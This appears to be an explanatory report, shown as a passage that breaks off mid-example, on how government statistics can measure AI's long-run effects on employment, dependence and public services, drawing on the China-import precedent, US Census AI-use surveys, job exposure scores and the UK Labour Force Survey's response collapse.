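# Public Statistics for Tracking the Long-Run Effects of Advanced AI

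## Why slow-building harms escape ordinary statistics

Public statistics on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are figures that governments collect, or could collect, to find out how AI affects people's work, abilities and public services over years and decades. Governments already publish many figures on employment, pay, health and benefits, but officials designed most of them to answer other questions, such as how many people are out of work this month. A wave of factory closures in a single quarter shows up quickly in these figures, but a harm that grows a little each year in a small part of the population may not show up for a decade.

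Three harms of this kind need separate measurement. Displacement is the loss of work to AI, whether through layoffs or because employers stop offering jobs. If a law firm that used to hire twenty graduates a year now hires twelve, nobody loses a job or claims unemployment benefit, and the eight people who would have been hired don't know it. Dependence is reliance on AI that leaves a person or organisation worse off, or unable to cope, without it. A hospital is dependent if its staff can no longer read scans during a software outage. Reliance alone does not count, since most people rely on calculators without harm. A degraded service has become less accurate, slower, harder to reach or harder to challenge. A benefits office that uses AI to settle claims in half the time but wrongly refuses more of them has degraded its service, even though its waiting times have improved.

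### What statistical agencies collect

A statistical agency is a public body that collects data to describe a country, not to make decisions about individuals. Examples are the US Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics, Britain's Office for National Statistics and Statistics Denmark. If a statistical agency learns of undeclared income, it only adds the income to a total and does not pursue the person who earned it, as a tax office would.

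The agencies' most familiar tool is the survey of a sample of people or firms. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers more than 65,000 households a month. Agencies can use surveys to ask about things that no office records, such as whether someone uses AI at home, but the samples can be too small to study narrow groups. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, judged the Current Population Survey unsuitable for studying programmers aged 22 to 25. A panel is a survey that questions the same people or firms repeatedly. Only a panel can show whether the people who lost work in one year had recovered their old pay five years later; a fresh sample each year can show only whether people in general earn more or less than before.

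Administrative records are data that government holds to run its programmes, such as tax, payroll or benefit files. They cover almost everyone in the programme, and nobody has to fill in an extra form, but they contain only what the programme needs. American employers report each worker's wages to a state unemployment insurance office, but most states do not require them to report the worker's occupation (Washington state has begun to). Linked data are records about the same person or firm from different sources, usually joined through a shared identifier. If an agency joins firms' survey answers about AI to their payroll records, it can see whether hiring fell at the firms that adopted AI, which it could not learn from either source alone.

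To turn any of these data into a finding about harm, a tracking system needs four things. The first is a measure of AI exposure, meaning how much of the work of a person, job or firm AI could do or is doing. Potential and actual exposure can differ widely, as with a translator whose employer forbids AI software. The second is a measure of the outcome that may be harmed, such as employment, skill, health or the accuracy of a benefit decision. The third is a baseline, a measurement taken before the change being studied. The fourth is a comparison group, the people or firms used to estimate what would have happened without the change. If employment falls by 8 percent at call centres that adopt AI and by 6 percent at call centres that do not, the effect of AI is a fall of about 2 percentage points, provided employment would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

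### The precedent of Chinese imports

Governments have missed a slow harm of this sort before. Between 1991 and 2007 the share of US spending that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percent, rising fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Few economists expected much damage, because they assumed that workers move easily between industries and regions. On that assumption, a furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, whose factory closes will end up little worse off than a service worker with similar skills in Houston or Miami (Autor et al., 2021). The economist Gordon Hanson later told Planet Money, a US economics newsletter, that economists had thought the country could handle moving a couple of million factory workers into other sectors.

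Official figures at the time gave little reason to doubt this. In January 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began asking employers who made large layoffs whether they were moving the work elsewhere. *Extended Mass Layoffs Associated with Domestic and Overseas Relocations, First Quarter 2004* reported the first results. Of the 239,361 workers in large layoffs that quarter, employers tied 4,633, about 2 percent, to work moving overseas. They gave import competition as the reason for laying off another 1,182.

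Both numbers were accurate but narrow. The bureau counted a layoff only if the employer had at least 50 workers, at least 50 people claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks, and the layoff lasted more than 30 days. It left out small layoffs and firms that moved work abroad without laying anyone off. It also relied on employers to name the cause. A manufacturer that had lost its orders to a Chinese rival could truthfully have answered "slack work" (16,999 workers that quarter) or "financial difficulty" (15,755). The same table had a row for automation, but the bureau withheld those figures under its disclosure rules.

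Auditors noticed the gap, though the political debate at the time was more about call centres and software than factories. In September 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Current Government Data Provide Limited Insight into Offshoring of Services*. CNN/Money (2004) reported GAO's warning about gaps in the data, along with the Labor Department's finding that overseas outsourcing explained only a small fraction of large layoffs. GAO's 2005 report, *Offshoring of Services*, stated that "no federal data series directly measures the extent of offshoring or its effects", a line quoted in Nextgov's *Scant data on overseas outsourcing* (2005). The GAO report also found wide agreement among experts that "pockets of workers" would lose their jobs even if total employment held up, but nobody could say where those pockets were or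 how severe the losses would be.

The answer came in 2012, when Autor, Dorn and Hanson circulated *The China Syndrome* as a working paper; a journal published it the following year. Their method supplied all four of the things listed above. For exposure, they divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties within which people live and work, and gave each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports:

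exposure of zone *i* = Σ over industries *j* of (*Lᵢⱼ* / *Lⱼ*) × (Δ*Mⱼ* / *Lᵢ*)

Here *Lᵢⱼ* is the number of workers in industry *j* in the zone, *Lⱼ* the number in that industry nationally, Δ*Mⱼ* the rise in Chinese imports of that industry's goods, and *Lᵢ* the total number of workers in the zone. The formula assigns a zone with 2 percent of the country's furniture workers 2 percent of the rise in furniture imports. Adding up these amounts across industries and dividing by the zone's workforce gives dollars of new imports per worker. The economists compared jobs, wages and benefit claims in more and less exposed zones, using the census for the baseline. Since American demand could also drive imports, they used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from Chinese supply.

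A rise of $1,000 in imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Census data from the 1970s and 1980s, before the imports arrived, show that the zones China would later hit hardest had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's (2013) cautious estimate is that the imports reduced national manufacturing employment by 1.53 million jobs between 1990 and 2007, with about 982,000 of those losses after 2000. The national total also assumes that less exposed zones did not gain the jobs that exposed zones lost. Spread evenly, the losses after 2000 come to about 35,000 jobs a quarter, compared with fewer than 6,000 workers in the two layoff categories of early 2004. The comparison is rough because the layoff figure counts people in large layoffs, while the other measures the harm itself, a shortfall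 of jobs that includes jobs factories never filled.

The first measurement of the local damage came eleven years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about twenty years after the import growth began. Slow data explain only part of this delay. The estimate for the 1990s, which implied 548,000 lost jobs, needed no figures from after 2000, so an economist who had thought to make it could probably have done so by the mid-2000s. Relevant research already existed. *Places versus people*, a 2025 study by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, lists work from the 1990s showing that people who lose jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less for good, and work from 2000 showing that less educated workers seldom leave a declining area. In *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* (2026), Hanson blames misunderstandings within economics, saying the profession underestimated how tightly factories clustered, how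 lasting the loss of a factory job was, and how slowly people move.

### Four reasons for the blind spot

The simplest reason is that averages can hide large losses in small groups. If an occupation employs one worker in a hundred and loses a tenth of its jobs, national employment falls by 0.1 percent at most, and by less if some of those people find other work. A change that small is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a monthly survey. Local job totals can also mislead, because they can recover when the affected workers do not. Using linked payroll and census records for 2000 to 2019, *Places versus people* found that the areas most exposed to Chinese imports more than made up their job losses after 2010, but that the exposed workers, on average, did not recover. They were more likely to leave employment or to take worse-paid work outside manufacturing, while many of the new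 jobs went to people entering work for the first time.

Another difficulty is the lack of a baseline. Trade economists could use customs records of imports and decades of census counts of factory workers, but there are far fewer earlier records for AI. In January 2025 the American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts. Its summary, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that very little information on AI adoption has been measured the same way over time. In 2018 and 2021, for example, the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covered the use of five particular technologies over one year, while in 2019 and 2023 it covered AI in general over three years. The problem is clearest with dependence on AI, because once a team has worked with AI for five years, no test can measure what its members could do beforehand.

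Slow-building harms can also go unnoticed because no agency is responsible for looking for them. Damage from trade did appear in the government's accounts, but largely as disability spending. *The China Syndrome* found that in areas exposed to Chinese imports, disability insurance payments per head rose by more than thirty times as many dollars as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Officials who ran disability insurance had no reason to ask why claims were rising in furniture towns.

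The gap is wider in public services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a count of 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector. They found fewer than twenty independent audits or assessments of deployed systems published in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Their employer, Eticas, carries out such audits and would gain from more of them, and nobody knows how many of the 234 systems are in use. Still, their point about mandates does not depend on the count. The AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 test the most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but their remit does not include measuring how deployed systems treat the people they score and serve.

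Publication lags are the last reason, and they matter less than one might expect. Results from the Annual Business Survey's questions on AI use in 2020 to 2022 were published only in autumn 2024, and Census Bureau statistics drawn from linked payroll records run about three quarters behind. Participants in the American Economic Association session thought the fuller data worth the wait because they expected the main effects of AI to emerge over the medium to longer term. Two years is a long wait for figures on a fast-moving technology, but it is much shorter than the eleven years in the trade case, most of which passed because nobody had put the available figures together.

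### Why AI is harder to track than trade

In 2017 a panel of the US National Academies wrote that observers of automation were in many respects "flying blind." The follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), describes enormous progress since then, much of it from business surveys that agencies can now link to payroll records. However, AI changes faster than the questions and categories used to measure it. Chinese shoes, by contrast, were much the same in 2007 as in 1995, and customs officers filed them under the same code in both years. The current US list of occupations dates from 2018 and has no code that refers to AI. Its replacement is due in 2028 and is meant to serve until 2037. Rewording a survey question to keep up makes its results harder to compare over time. When the Census Bureau broadened its regular question to businesses in November 2025, from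 AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, the recorded share of users jumped from 10 to 17 percent.

AI also reaches many sectors at once, which may leave researchers without a good comparison group. They could measure the damage from Chinese competition because it was concentrated in a limited set of goods, such as luggage, toys and footwear, and so hit some towns far harder than others. AI is arriving in offices, hospitals and schools together, often inside software whose users do not know it is there. By the end of 2000, 89 percent of US businesses with 100 or more employees used the internet for basic purposes such as email, and the few that did not were too unusual to make a good comparison. Only 13 percent used it for more demanding purposes such as online sales, so researchers could still compare firms by how much they did with it. For the same reason,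 participants in the American Economic Association session said it was urgent to ask businesses how they use AI, not only whether they do.

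## Measuring who uses AI and how much

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI use, so researchers survey firms and workers, look at what companies buy, or rely on AI developers' logs of their own customers. These methods cover different people and count different things as use, so the published estimates differ widely.

### The Census Bureau's business surveys

The most frequently published official figure on AI use comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, to which the US Census Bureau added questions on AI in September 2023. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*. The bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the form once every twelve weeks for a year. Only businesses with employees take part, which leaves out self-employed people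 without staff. The sample also excludes farms, railways, the Postal Service and the central bank, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

Most businesses that receive the survey do not reply. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B*, filed in 2024, gave an expected response rate of at least 30 percent. Goldschlag puts the actual rate at 10 to 15 percent, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. That is plenty for a national percentage but not for much detail. The bureau withholds any figure that might reveal an individual firm's answer, so about 28 percent of its state-level figures on AI use from 2023 to 2025 are missing.

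The wording of the question has mattered even more than the number of replies. The old question asked about AI used in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes was 3.7 percent in September 2023, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), and about 10 percent two years later. A broader question introduced in November 2025 gave 17.3 percent in its first round. A furniture maker whose bookkeeper used a chatbot to write payment reminders could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November without any change in its use of AI.

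A researcher cannot make the series consistent by multiplying the old figures by 1.7, because the change affected industries differently, and there is no reason to think the ratios would have been the same in 2023. The share rose by 7.5 percentage points among manufacturers, to about two and a half times its old level, and by 10.6 points among professional firms, such as lawyers and accountants, to about one and a half times its old level. The software developer Simon Willison redrew the series by firm size and left a gap at the change instead of joining the lines (Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). An agency can link the old and new figures by asking half its sample the old questions and half the new ones for a few rounds, but only while the change is happening.

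The bureau reworded the question again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434. The form now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Its examples also changed from machine learning and voice recognition to marketing, coding, pricing and customer service, which may remind some owners of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

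In the latest Census results, 25.0 percent of US businesses with employees said they had used "SI" in any business function during the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the results. The share fell from 24.6 percent in the last round under the previous wording to 24.2 percent in the first round under the new wording. This drop is weak evidence that the rewording affected the answers, since the share had fallen by 1.4 points between two rounds early in 2026 with no change in wording.

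The "do not know" answers may be a better sign of confusion. They made up 10 to 11 percent of replies in late 2025, and International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported 13.9 percent this December, though it noted that nobody had established a link to the new name. The bureau includes these answers in the total when it calculates the percentage of businesses using AI, so a confused owner who would otherwise have said yes lowers the figure. The survey may change again, since the bureau invited comments on new AI questions in September 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

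The bureau's Annual Business Survey goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 firms, depending on the year. Firms must answer it by law, whereas the biweekly survey is voluntary. In years when the bureau includes AI questions, the longer form leaves room to ask how AI has affected a firm's need for workers and skills. Between 3 and 6 percent of firms reported using AI in the 2018 and 2019 surveys, and about 6 percent did in the 2023 survey, which mostly covers the time before ChatGPT.

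Neither survey has yet shown how much firms use AI. The closest measure is an occasional supplement to the biweekly survey, last sent out between November 2025 and February 2026, which covers AI use in fifteen business functions and how many tasks AI has taken over from employees. Of the firms that reported any such tasks, 71 percent chose "a small number". The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older business surveys, was due to collect data on firms' AI spending for the first time, covering 2025. Its results for 2024 came out on 24 November 2026, according to Newsroom America, so at the same pace the first official spending figures will arrive in late 2027.

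### Workers, executives, payments and logs

Surveys of firms miss employees who use chatbots without telling anyone. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming therefore ask workers directly. Their Real-Time Population Survey has asked about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) every quarter since August 2024, and usually gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job. About 35 percent had used it in the previous week and 12 percent every day.

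Other surveys of workers give much lower figures for the same year. Gallup found that 19 percent used AI at work, and the Pew Research Center found 21 percent. Pew asks people how much of their work is done with AI, from "all" to "none", and counts those who answer "some" or more. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish one email a week would probably answer "yes" to Bick and colleagues and "not much" to Pew. All these surveys miss AI that workers use without recognising it, and all are too small to follow narrow groups.

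Senior managers are more likely to know what their firm has bought. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The American answers came from 1,032 executives in a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey that had asked about AI only once, in November 2025. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use across the group was an hour and a half a week.

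Payment records don't depend on people's memory. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, publishes the share of its customers that pay for AI models or tools. That share rose from 6.6 percent at the beginning of 2023 to 26 percent in January 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026. A payment doesn't show that anyone at the firm uses the AI, and the index misses free chatbots and AI included in software the firm already had. Ramp's customers also differ from American businesses as a whole, so Goldschlag warns against using the index to estimate national rates without reweighting it.

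AI developers can observe use directly. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT, and Microsoft researchers used conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to rate each occupation. Anthropic's first study found that software development and writing together made up about half of use, and that in 36 percent of occupations people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. But the researchers inferred occupations from the content of the conversations, so a student asking for help with a contract could be mistaken for a paralegal.

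Each developer also sees only its own customers. If a law firm moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, legal work falls in OpenAI's logs even though the lawyers use AI as much as before. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, adds that companies log AI use inconsistently and that this use is often embedded in larger computer systems, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about a whole population.

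### From 9 percent to 78 percent

Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent. The table shows these two estimates alongside other figures for that year reported by Goldschlag and Allen.

| Source | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question, 2025 average | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 9% of firms |
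| Census Bureau, new question, December | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Pew, 2025 | At least some of one's work done with AI | 21% of workers |
| Ramp, January | A paid AI subscription | 26% of Ramp's business customers |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November | Generative AI used for one's job | 41% of workers |
| Atlanta Fed executives, November | Text generation with language models | 54%, weighted by employment |
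| Atlanta Fed executives, November | Any of seven technologies | 78%, weighted by employment |

The Census question accounts for the first part of the gap, from 9 or 10 percent to 18 percent. Another part comes from counting workers instead of firms. Goldschlag's chart presents the 78 percent as a share of businesses, but Allen explains that it is closer to the share of workers at firms that use AI. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of the town's firms use it, but 91 percent of its workers are at a firm that does. US employment is nearly as concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all US firms and employ 27 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

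Firm size cannot explain most of the gap between the two surveys, although Allen thinks it explains a considerable share. In February 2026 about 30 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees answered yes to the Census question, and smaller businesses did so less often, so no weighting by size could bring the Census figure much above 30 percent. Removing the employment weights from the Atlanta survey lowers its figure only from 78 to 69 percent, although large firms are still heavily overrepresented among its 1,032 answers.

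The list of technologies affects the figure more. The Atlanta Fed asked about seven categories, including robotics, self-driving vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a warehouse with a robotic arm and no chatbot could count as an AI user. Counting only firms that generate text with language models lowers the figure to 54 percent.

Nobody has fully explained the remaining difference between roughly 30 and 54 percent. Yotzov and colleagues think executives know more about their firm's technology than whoever fills in a government form. Goldschlag is sceptical, because Census researchers who compared answers from owners, managers and office staff found that the respondent's role could account for only a modest difference. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use.

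For tracking displacement, the share of workers at firms that use AI is more useful than the share of firms that use it, because a change at one large employer can affect more jobs than changes at hundreds of small ones. A single source's trend is also safer to use than its level, provided the question wording stays the same. Growth rates still differ between sources. The Census Bureau, using its old question, recorded a 68 percent rise in AI use in the year to September 2025, while use among workers in the Real-Time Population Survey grew by 31 percent in the year to November, from a much higher starting point.

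Yes-or-no questions about AI use will also become less useful as adoption spreads, as they did for the internet. By October 2026 about 41 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees said they used AI. Once nearly all of them do, researchers will need figures on spending, hours of use or the number of tasks involved.

### Scoring jobs by what AI could do

The main US household survey on employment has no question about AI. To use it, researchers give every occupation an exposure score, usually for potential rather than actual use. They begin with a list of the tasks that make up the job. Experts, or an AI model, then rate how well AI could do each task. Finally, the researchers average the ratings, usually giving more weight to the more important tasks:

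exposure of occupation *o* = Σ over tasks *t* of *wₜ* × *rₜ*

Here *rₜ* is the rating of task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *wₜ* is its weight, with the weights adding to 1. Suppose a legal secretary's job is 40 percent drafting letters, 30 percent scheduling, 20 percent court filing, and 10 percent greeting clients. AI could draft the letters (rated 1), could do the scheduling and filing with extra software (0.5 each), and could not greet clients (0). The score is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.65.

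Researchers can then score an industry or a town by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each. A town whose workers were half legal secretaries (0.65) and half roofers (0.05) would score 0.35. Felten, Raj and Seamans did this in 2021 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual count of jobs by occupation. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs used the same kind of calculation to estimate that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States.

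Researchers score actual exposure by replacing the ratings with evidence of use. If the developers' logs show people using AI to draft legal letters but not for the secretary's other tasks, the observed score is at most 0.40. It could be far lower, because a task can appear in the logs when only a few of the people who do it use AI. Lee describes the 2023 language-model exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues as measures of potential rather than actual use. Cost, missing data, company rules, managers' beliefs and workers' reluctance can keep a firm from using a system that is good enough for the job.

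Potential scores have other weaknesses. Every legal secretary in the country gets the same score, including one whose employer has banned AI. The ratings also go out of date, since a list drawn up for text-only systems leaves out work that AI can now do with images or by operating software. If researchers keep updating the ratings, they can no longer tell whether a job has changed or only its score. The best remedy is probably to publish dated versions and keep the old ones, so that a study can use scores from before the effects began.

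Potential scores have an advantage over observed use because they do not depend on how any particular firm is doing. They are based on what a job involves, much as China's exports to other countries did not depend on American demand. Lee points out that firms choose to adopt AI where they expect the largest gains, and that a shortage of workers can prompt them to invest in it. If AI users then hire less than other firms, the difference may predate the AI. Potential scores can still mislead if the same jobs were changing for another reason, such as the spread of remote work. They help to identify a comparison group, but observed use is the measure of whether firms have adopted AI.

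On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a classification of jobs by AI exposure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), as part of its work on employment projections. Researchers previously chose among several competing scores, so two studies of the same jobs could disagree simply because they sorted them differently. The official classification gives researchers a common starting point, but they still need data on observed use because job categories can't show whether a particular employer has adopted AI.

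### The Labor Department's agreements with technology firms

The Labor Department, which includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics, has turned to technology companies for data on AI use. In 2026 the acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, said that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many of them because "the government does not have the data", and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data (Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*). The data are meant to show how businesses use AI and how the technology companies expect adoption to change. The department intends to publish the findings.

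Axios did not report the terms of the arrangement, so it is unclear whether the companies hand over records or only summaries, how often they do so, how they define a business user and how long the arrangement lasts. Most importantly, it is unclear whether the government can match the business customers in the data to payroll records. If it can, an agency could compare hiring at firms before and after they bought AI. Totals by industry would show only that use is rising.

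The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), published before the agreements, gives an idea of what they could contain. It suggested that developers share anonymised usage statistics in a standard form, which the department could link to employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation. Payroll and recruitment companies such as ADP and LinkedIn would supply data on jobs and pay. Goldschlag would go further and match AI companies' business customers to government records inside the statistical agencies, under their confidentiality rules. The Census Bureau already does something similar with firms that hold patents.

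It is also unclear what would happen if a company stopped taking part. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention and creates no enforceable duty, so a company could probably withdraw when its lawyers, owners or business plans changed. The government might then lose future data and, if the company had kept the underlying logs to itself, the only comparable record of the past. If the department published only a combined total, a large developer's departure would look like a fall in AI use. The department could reduce these risks by storing past data itself, requiring notice before a company leaves, and publishing each company's figures separately.

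Voluntary reporting also risks bias from the start. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, written in May 2026, before Sonderling announced the agreements, warned that firms whose use of AI has had sensitive effects on their workers may decline to share data. This bias can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 equally large firms have cut hiring by 10 percent because of AI and the other 80 have not changed. The true average cut is 2 percent. If half of the 20 refuse to report, the average among the remaining 90 firms is 1.1 percent, and the data give no sign that half of the affected firms are missing. Voluntary agreements are faster, however, because the department can sign them without a new law, and companies that cooperate willingly may explain what their figures mean.

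Compulsory reporting would bring in the reluctant firms. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require the employers it covers to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining substantially due to AI. But employers required to report may still not know the cause. A firm that adopts AI while reorganising two departments and losing a major customer can't reliably tell which change eliminated a given job. The employers who explained their layoffs in 2004 had the same difficulty. Firms that prefer not to report could also define AI narrowly or describe every cut as a reorganisation.

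The case for requiring firms to report is stronger for facts they can look up, such as which AI services they buy, when they began and how much they spend. Agencies could then estimate the effect on jobs by comparing firms, without asking employers to judge it. Congress already requires firms to answer the Annual Business Survey, so including a few such questions every year would take less work to set up than a separate reporting system. The voluntary agreements would still be useful for details that few employers record, such as which tasks their staff give to AI.

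## What happens when people stop answering surveys

Governments can require firms to answer questions about AI, as the US Census Bureau does in its Annual Business Survey, but they seldom require households to answer. In October 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing estimates from its Labour Force Survey because so few people were answering. Interviewers for the survey question the people at a random sample of addresses five times, at three-month intervals. The survey is the source of the UK's unemployment rate, and the Bank of England uses it when setting interest rates.

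### The collapse of the UK Labour Force Survey

The response rate had been falling long before the pandemic, from about 70 percent in 2001 to 39 percent in 2019, according to the London Datastore, a website run by the city's government. In March 2020 the pandemic forced interviewers to stop visiting homes and work by telephone. ONS then had to find a household's phone number before inviting it to take part, according to the Economics Observatory, a site where academics explain economic questions. Renters and people born abroad became less likely to respond than other people. ONS doubled the sample of new addresses in July 2020 to compensate for the lost responses, then cut the extra sample in stages.

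Meanwhile ONS was building an online replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which was due to take over in September 2023. In April 2023 ONS put the switch back by six months, but in July it still cut the old survey's sample to its pre-pandemic size. The statistics watchdog judged that this had made the quality problems worse (Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023)). ONS's own response rates for Great Britain show the fall and the partial recovery:

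| Quarter | Households responding |
|---|---|
| April–June 2013 | 47.9% |
| April–June 2022 | 21.0% |
| January–March 2023 | 16.9% |
| April–June 2023 | 14.6% |
| July–September 2024 | 19.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 25.1% |

Other official response rates are higher because they count some households that did not answer that quarter. If a household answers in one quarter but is unavailable in the next, ONS reuses its old answers once. *Letter from Sir Ian Diamond National Statistician to Dame Meg Hillier* (Diamond, 2024) puts the lowest response rate of 2023 at 17.4 percent, which counts these households and covers the whole UK.

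ONS caused some of the loss itself. To save interviewers' time, it recorded households that had failed to answer twice in a row as refusals and stopped trying to reach them. According to ONS, the category containing these households made up 25 percent of the British sample in July to September 2024, more than the share that answered. ONS ended the practice in December 2025.

The suspension began as a one-week delay to the October figures, announced in ONS's *Partial rescheduling of UK labour market statistics publication* (2023), but the survey estimates did not return until February 2024. In the meantime, ONS (2023) projected its earlier estimates forward using payroll tax records and claims for unemployment benefits. These are imperfect substitutes because payroll records leave out the self-employed and some unemployed people do not claim benefits. When the survey estimates returned, they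 had lost their accredited status, an official mark of quality.

ONS raised its payments to households from £10 to £50, brought back home visits, hired interviewers and enlarged the sample again. By January to March 2026 the data covered 80,078 people, up from about 44,000 at the low point and only 5 percent fewer than in late 2019 (ONS, 2026). The response rate has recovered much less, because ONS increased the number of people covered partly by approaching more addresses. In the following quarter the rate for the whole UK fell from 25.5 to 23.4 percent (EconoTimes, *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily*, 2026). A staffing error had left the telephone team short of people in May.

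The replacement is now more than three years late. In early trials, 39 percent of households answered the first questionnaire, compared with 30 percent for the old survey, but the new questionnaire was too long and many people gave up partway through. ONS has since split it in two, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) describes. A 15-minute survey called Core will go to the same people repeatedly, while a longer one called Plus will go to about 90,000 households a quarter without following them over time. In April 2026 the regulator found that ONS had fully met four of its twelve recommendations and that running the old and new surveys together was still straining ONS's resources. ONS now aims to switch in 2027.

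In September 2026 a House of Commons committee published a report on what had gone wrong, with recommendations on leadership, board oversight, funding and culture. On 20 November the UK Statistics Authority, ONS's parent body, accepted the findings in full, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). It agreed that organisational culture had been a significant factor, and conceded that a lack of progress on sharing data between departments had held it back. The government said it shared the committee's concerns about the handling of the replacement survey. People's growing reluctance to answer surveys would have hurt ONS under any management, but cutting the old survey's sample after postponing the new one was an avoidable mistake.

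### A slower decline in the United States

The response rate for the US Current Population Survey has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s in about fifteen years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' April 2026 report to Congress on modernising the survey. The sample is still 60,000 eligible households, as it was in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. A change in fewer than 50 answers could now move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Twenty years ago the bureau could tell a monthly change of 0.18 points from chance, but it now needs two months of data to be equally sure. The Economics Observatory also considers political pressure on the bureau, whose commissioner President Trump dismissed in August 2025, troubling for public trust.

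The survey interviewed no households in October 2025 because a budget dispute had shut down the federal government. As a result, the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The bureau could collect October payroll figures from employers afterwards because firms keep records, but it could not interview households late, since few people remember exactly how they looked for work in a particular week.

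The modernisation plan in the bureau's report would let people answer online. People may answer differently on a screen than they would to an interviewer, which could change the measured unemployment rate even if the economy had not changed. The bureau and the Census Bureau therefore propose running a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months, which would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate over two months of data. They ran a similar but smaller test before the last major redesign, in 1994. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, and the bureau cites Britain's experience as a reason to pay for it. The bureau mentions AI only as a possible subject for a larger redesign later.

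### Why low response can mislead

A low response rate does not make a survey wrong by itself. If the people who answer are just like those who do not, the result is only less precise, and the agency can make up for that by approaching more people. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its approximate size is:

bias = Cov(*ρ*, *Y*) / *ρ̄*

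Here *Y* is the outcome, which is 1 for a person with a job and 0 for a person without one. *ρ* is the person's probability of responding, and *ρ̄* is the average of those probabilities, which is the response rate. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two things rise and fall together. It is negative if people with jobs are less likely to respond, and zero if having a job makes no difference to the probability of responding.

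Suppose that 75 percent of people are employed, and that 15 percent of the employed respond to a survey, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. If an agency approaches 10,000 people, 1,125 of the 7,500 employed people and 500 of the other 2,500 respond, so about 69 percent of respondents are employed. In the formula, the covariance is the 5-point gap in response rates multiplied by the shares of people with and without jobs, or −0.05 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ −0.0094. Dividing that by the overall response rate of 0.1625 gives an underestimate of nearly 6 percentage points.

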